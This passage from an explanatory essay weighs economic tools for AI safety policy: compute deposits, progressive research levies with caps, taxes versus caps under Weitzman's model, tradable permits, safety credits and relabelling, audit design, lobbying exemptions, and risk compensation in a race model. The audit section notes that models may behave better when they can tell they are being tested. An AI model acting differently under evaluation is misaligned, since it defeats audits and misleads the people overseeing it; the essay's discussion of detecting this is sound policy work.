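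*AI Cap-and-Trade* suggests a deposit instead, which an AI company would pay in advance and get back with interest if its model caused no safety problem within a set period. If better testing lowered the chance of a problem from 5% to 2%, a $1 billion deposit would make that testing worth $30 million to the company. The refund depends on whether problems occur rather than on an auditor's opinion, but it also gives the company a reason to hide them. The deposit adds little incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because a company that expects to lose everything in one hardly cares about losing the deposit too.

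Spending the revenue on independent safety research avoids some of these difficulties, since the government chooses the projects. The developer in the example pays $12.4 million, which is more than its whole safety budget. Researchers would need chips for some of this work, so the grants should cover compute or come with access to it. Developers might cut their own safety spending because somebody else is paying, in which case total safety spending would rise by less than the fund's budget.

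### Charging only large-scale research

A tax on all compute also falls on chatbots, hospitals and weather forecasts. felipecalerof proposes charging AI companies only for the compute they use in research and development, and only above a certain amount. The tax rate would rise with use until the company reached a hard cap. A separate limit on individual training runs would stop it from putting its whole allowance into one model.

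Under a hypothetical schedule, a company would pay no tax on its first 100 units of research compute, 20% on the next 100 and 60% on the next 100, with a cap at 300. A company using 250 units would owe tax equal to the price of 50 units, or 20% on average. But each extra unit would cost it 60% more than the market price, so its incentive to stop adding compute would be three times as strong as under a flat 20% tax. A university or start-up using 90 units would pay nothing.

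Such a levy is also harder to avoid than a flat compute tax. In Gan's model of the race, developers who lose compute move chips from serving customers to research, and a levy on research makes that more expensive.

Safety research is also research, so it would need a credit under this plan. felipecalerof instead proposes raising the cap for a company with an approved safety case, a documented argument that it can manage the risks of faster progress. This would be a strong incentive, because the company wants research compute more than almost anything else. It would also let a company that does good safety work develop more powerful systems sooner.

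Limits on each company mostly restrain the leaders and let those behind catch up, as felipecalerof acknowledges. A company might also split into smaller ones to stay below the threshold, so officials would have to count related companies together.

### Taxes, caps and tradable permits

A tax fixes the price of compute and leaves the quantity uncertain, while a cap does the reverse. In the 1970s, the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when the government doesn't know how much a reduction will cost.

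Suppose the government estimates that developers should give up 10 units of research compute. It expects the tenth unit to cost them $10 million and each further unit to cost $1 million more than the last, but its estimate for each unit could be $4 million too high or too low. With a cap, developers give up 10 units whatever the cost. With a tax of $10 million per unit, they give up 6 units if costs are higher than expected and 14 if they are lower. The next table shows how much worse off society is, on average, than if the government had known the costs.

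| How harm changes with research compute | Loss with a tax | Loss with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit does the same harm | $0 | $8 million |
| Each extra unit does $3 million more harm than the last | $18 million | $2 million |

When every unit does the same harm, it makes sense to cut less if cutting turns out to be expensive, and the tax lets developers do that. When harm rises steeply, cutting only 6 units leaves too much danger, so the cap is better. Weitzman's general result is

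advantage of a tax = V × (c − b) ÷ (2 × c²)

where V is the variance of the error in the cost estimate, here 16. The slope c shows how fast the cost of each further cut rises, and b shows how fast the harm from each further unit rises. A tax is better when c is larger than b.

felipecalerof reasons along these lines that caps suit catastrophic risk, which may appear suddenly once systems pass a certain level, and that taxes suit harms that grow gradually, such as disruption to jobs. But a dangerous threshold favours a cap only if the government has some idea where it is. If it could equally well be anywhere between 100 and 1,000 units of compute, each unit in that range adds the same expected harm, and the first row of the table applies. Evidence that narrows the range therefore strengthens the case for a cap.

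Caps have another advantage, however steeply harm rises with compute. A fixed tax restrains developers least when AI is advancing quickly and each chip is especially valuable, because cutting compute then costs them most. Those may also be the most dangerous times. A progressive levy with a cap above it solves part of this problem, since the rate rises as a company expands and the cap still limits compute if the tax proves too low.

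Under tradable permits, the government caps total use and lets companies buy and sell permits. This works well for carbon because a tonne does the same damage wherever someone emits it. felipecalerof points out that the same isn't true of compute. If a weather forecaster sells its permits to a leading AI lab, total compute stays the same but risk goes up. Giving permits away can make this worse. *AI Cap-and-Trade* describes one common method, which gives each company permits for a fixed fraction of its past use. A developer that had used 1,000 units might get 900 permits, so the companies that had raced hardest would get the most.

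Governments can also choose between taxing unsafe development and subsidising safe development. The Anh Han and co-authors compared the two in 2021. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, both reduce risk under certain conditions, but only taxes can overregulate, by reducing innovation more than is worthwhile. The tax in that study applied only to unsafe development. A flat compute tax would also fall on safe development, so it seems even more likely to overregulate.

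That is a good argument for putting some of the money into credits, but a weaker one for relying on them alone. A subsidy without a tax lowers the cost of developing AI, just as the subsidy for the licensed site made the factory's product cheaper. Han and co-authors also assume no international competition or cooperation. Jensen and colleagues note that governments competing with one another may regulate too little, in which case overregulation is the less urgent worry.

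### Relabelling capability work as safety

Any discount for safety compute gives developers a reason to label more of their compute as safety compute. In the example with a 20% credit, the developer buys $62 million of compute for capability work. If it relabels a tenth of that, it avoids $1.2 million of levy and collects another $1.2 million in credits. Its reported safety compute rises from $4.3 million to $10.6 million, although it runs no additional safety tests.

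Some cases are hard to classify even for an honest company. Training a model to reliably follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product. Denying the credit to any run whose results go into a more capable model would exclude some of the most useful safety work, while a looser rule would give the credit to much of ordinary training.

A levy on research tempts companies to do the opposite and report research compute as customer use. To check for this, felipecalerof suggests subtracting the compute a company uses for customers from the total it owns and comparing the remainder with the research compute it reports. Officials would need their own estimate of customer use, perhaps from sales records. A very large training run should be harder to disguise than thousands of small experiments.

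Penalties can also help. If a company that gets caught repays the money it gained plus a fine of f times that amount, cheating doesn't pay once

chance of getting caught × (1 + f) > 1

If the fine is four times the gain from a false claim, inspectors need to catch more than one false claim in five. That may be achievable for large runs but much harder for small ones that mix safety and capabilities work.

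If companies relabel other work as safety work to claim the credit, reported safety compute should jump when the credit starts, while the number of safety staff, tests and published results stays much the same. Inspectors could also check what happened to the models produced by a few of the claimed safety runs. If many of those models became products within months, the definition of safety work is probably too loose.

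### Audits that measure the wrong thing

Swedish plants that paid a charge on nitrogen oxides cut those emissions but increased some uncharged ones, because some ways of cutting nitrogen oxides produce more carbon monoxide, ammonia and other gases. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner attribute 23% of the scheme's total cost to these increases. An AI audit that covered only biological weapons could similarly lead developers to neglect cybersecurity or research on deception. Even its results on biological weapons may be unreliable if models behave better when they can tell they are being tested.

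Sweden required plants to measure their emissions continuously, and this measurement accounted for about 20% of the total cost. To discourage poor measurement, Sweden makes plants that don't meet the measurement rules use a calculated emissions figure, which is higher than a measured one would be. An AI charge could similarly apply the full rate to any developer that restricts an auditor's access or can't show what its chips did.

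If developers are only learning to pass the audit, their scores will improve while serious incidents continue at the same rate. Their models will also do noticeably worse on tests they haven't seen. Auditors can check for this by keeping some tests secret and changing them every year, and by testing a model again once customers are using it. A growing gap between these results and the regular audit scores would mean that passing the audit should no longer earn a tax discount.

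### Lobbying for exemptions

Norway's tax on nitrogen oxides shows that exemptions can eliminate most of a tax's revenue. The Norwegian government expects to collect 45 million kroner from the tax in 2026, plus a small amount from offshore petroleum. It estimates that exemptions for companies covered by an environmental agreement were worth about 1.7 billion kroner in 2025. Based on those figures, the exemptions cover more than 95% of what the tax could raise.

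In return for the exemption, the companies have agreed to limit their emissions, and an industry fund pays for equipment and other measures to reduce them. The industry itself wants to keep the tax. Norsk Industri's *Høring om avvikling eller videreføring av NOx-avgiften* (2026) argues against ending it before 2030, provided that the agreement continues for 2028 and 2029. A tax that hardly anyone pays can still be useful if it keeps companies in a strict agreement. An AI version would need targets as clear as tonnes of emissions, or companies would get the exemption for promises that nobody could check.

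Refunds can also create supporters for a charge. In 2024, Swedish power and heating plants as a group gained 35 million kronor from the scheme, while pulp and paper mills lost 43 million, so at least one large industry had a financial reason to defend it. Because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, those likely to gain from refunds could have a great deal of influence over the audit that determines who gains.

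To check whether lobbying has weakened a charge, officials can publish the share of all compute charged at the full rate and the value of each exemption. The share may fall because more developers are earning their discounts. But a fall is a warning sign if the exempt companies haven't improved on any outside measure, or if only one company could qualify for a new exemption.

### Developers that speed up when they feel safer

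Better safety work can lead a developer to take more risks elsewhere, much as a driver may go faster in a car with good brakes. Economists call this risk compensation. In Gan's model, when all developers in the race must raise safety from 5% to 25% of their compute, they also raise research from 50% to 75%, the most they can after meeting the requirement. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%.

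Developers speed up because more safety work reduces the danger that a delay would avoid, while the prize for winning is unchanged. They also speed up when safety research becomes more productive instead of larger. If safety researchers learn 25% more each month, the chance of catastrophe would drop to 63% at the old speed. In the race it drops only to 66%, because developers raise research to 61%.

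Limiting research as well would preserve the benefit. The first, second and fourth rows of the table below are Gan's results, and the other two come from solving Gan's equations for the shares shown.

| Safety share | Research share | Left for customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 45% | 75% |
| 25% | Free to rise, reaches 75% | 0% | 53.6% |
| 25% | Held at 50% | 25% | 46% |
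| 5% | Held at 25% | 70% | 66% |
| 25% | Held at 25% | 50% | 33% |

Faster research cancels about a quarter of the safety rule's improvement. The policy in the last row does much better, and even leaves customers with slightly more compute than they had at the start, although the most advanced systems arrive four months later. In the factory example, a subsidy for clean disposal similarly led the factory to produce more, and the tax on its product corrected that. A levy or cap on capability research would correct a safety credit in the same way.

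The size of the effect depends on Gan's assumptions. A real company couldn't stop serving customers entirely, so research would probably rise by less than in the second row. The model also assumes that safety compute actually improves safety. If developers met the 25% requirement partly by relabelling other work as safety work, they could speed up because they believed they were safer, leaving everyone worse off than before.

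If a safety rule led to risk compensation, companies would use a larger share of their compute for research and a smaller share for customers, and they would release major models more often. They might also start citing good audit results as a reason to remove restrictions or launch a model earlier. Regulators can only see the shift in compute if developers have to report how much they use for research, safety and customers, both before and after the rule takes effect.
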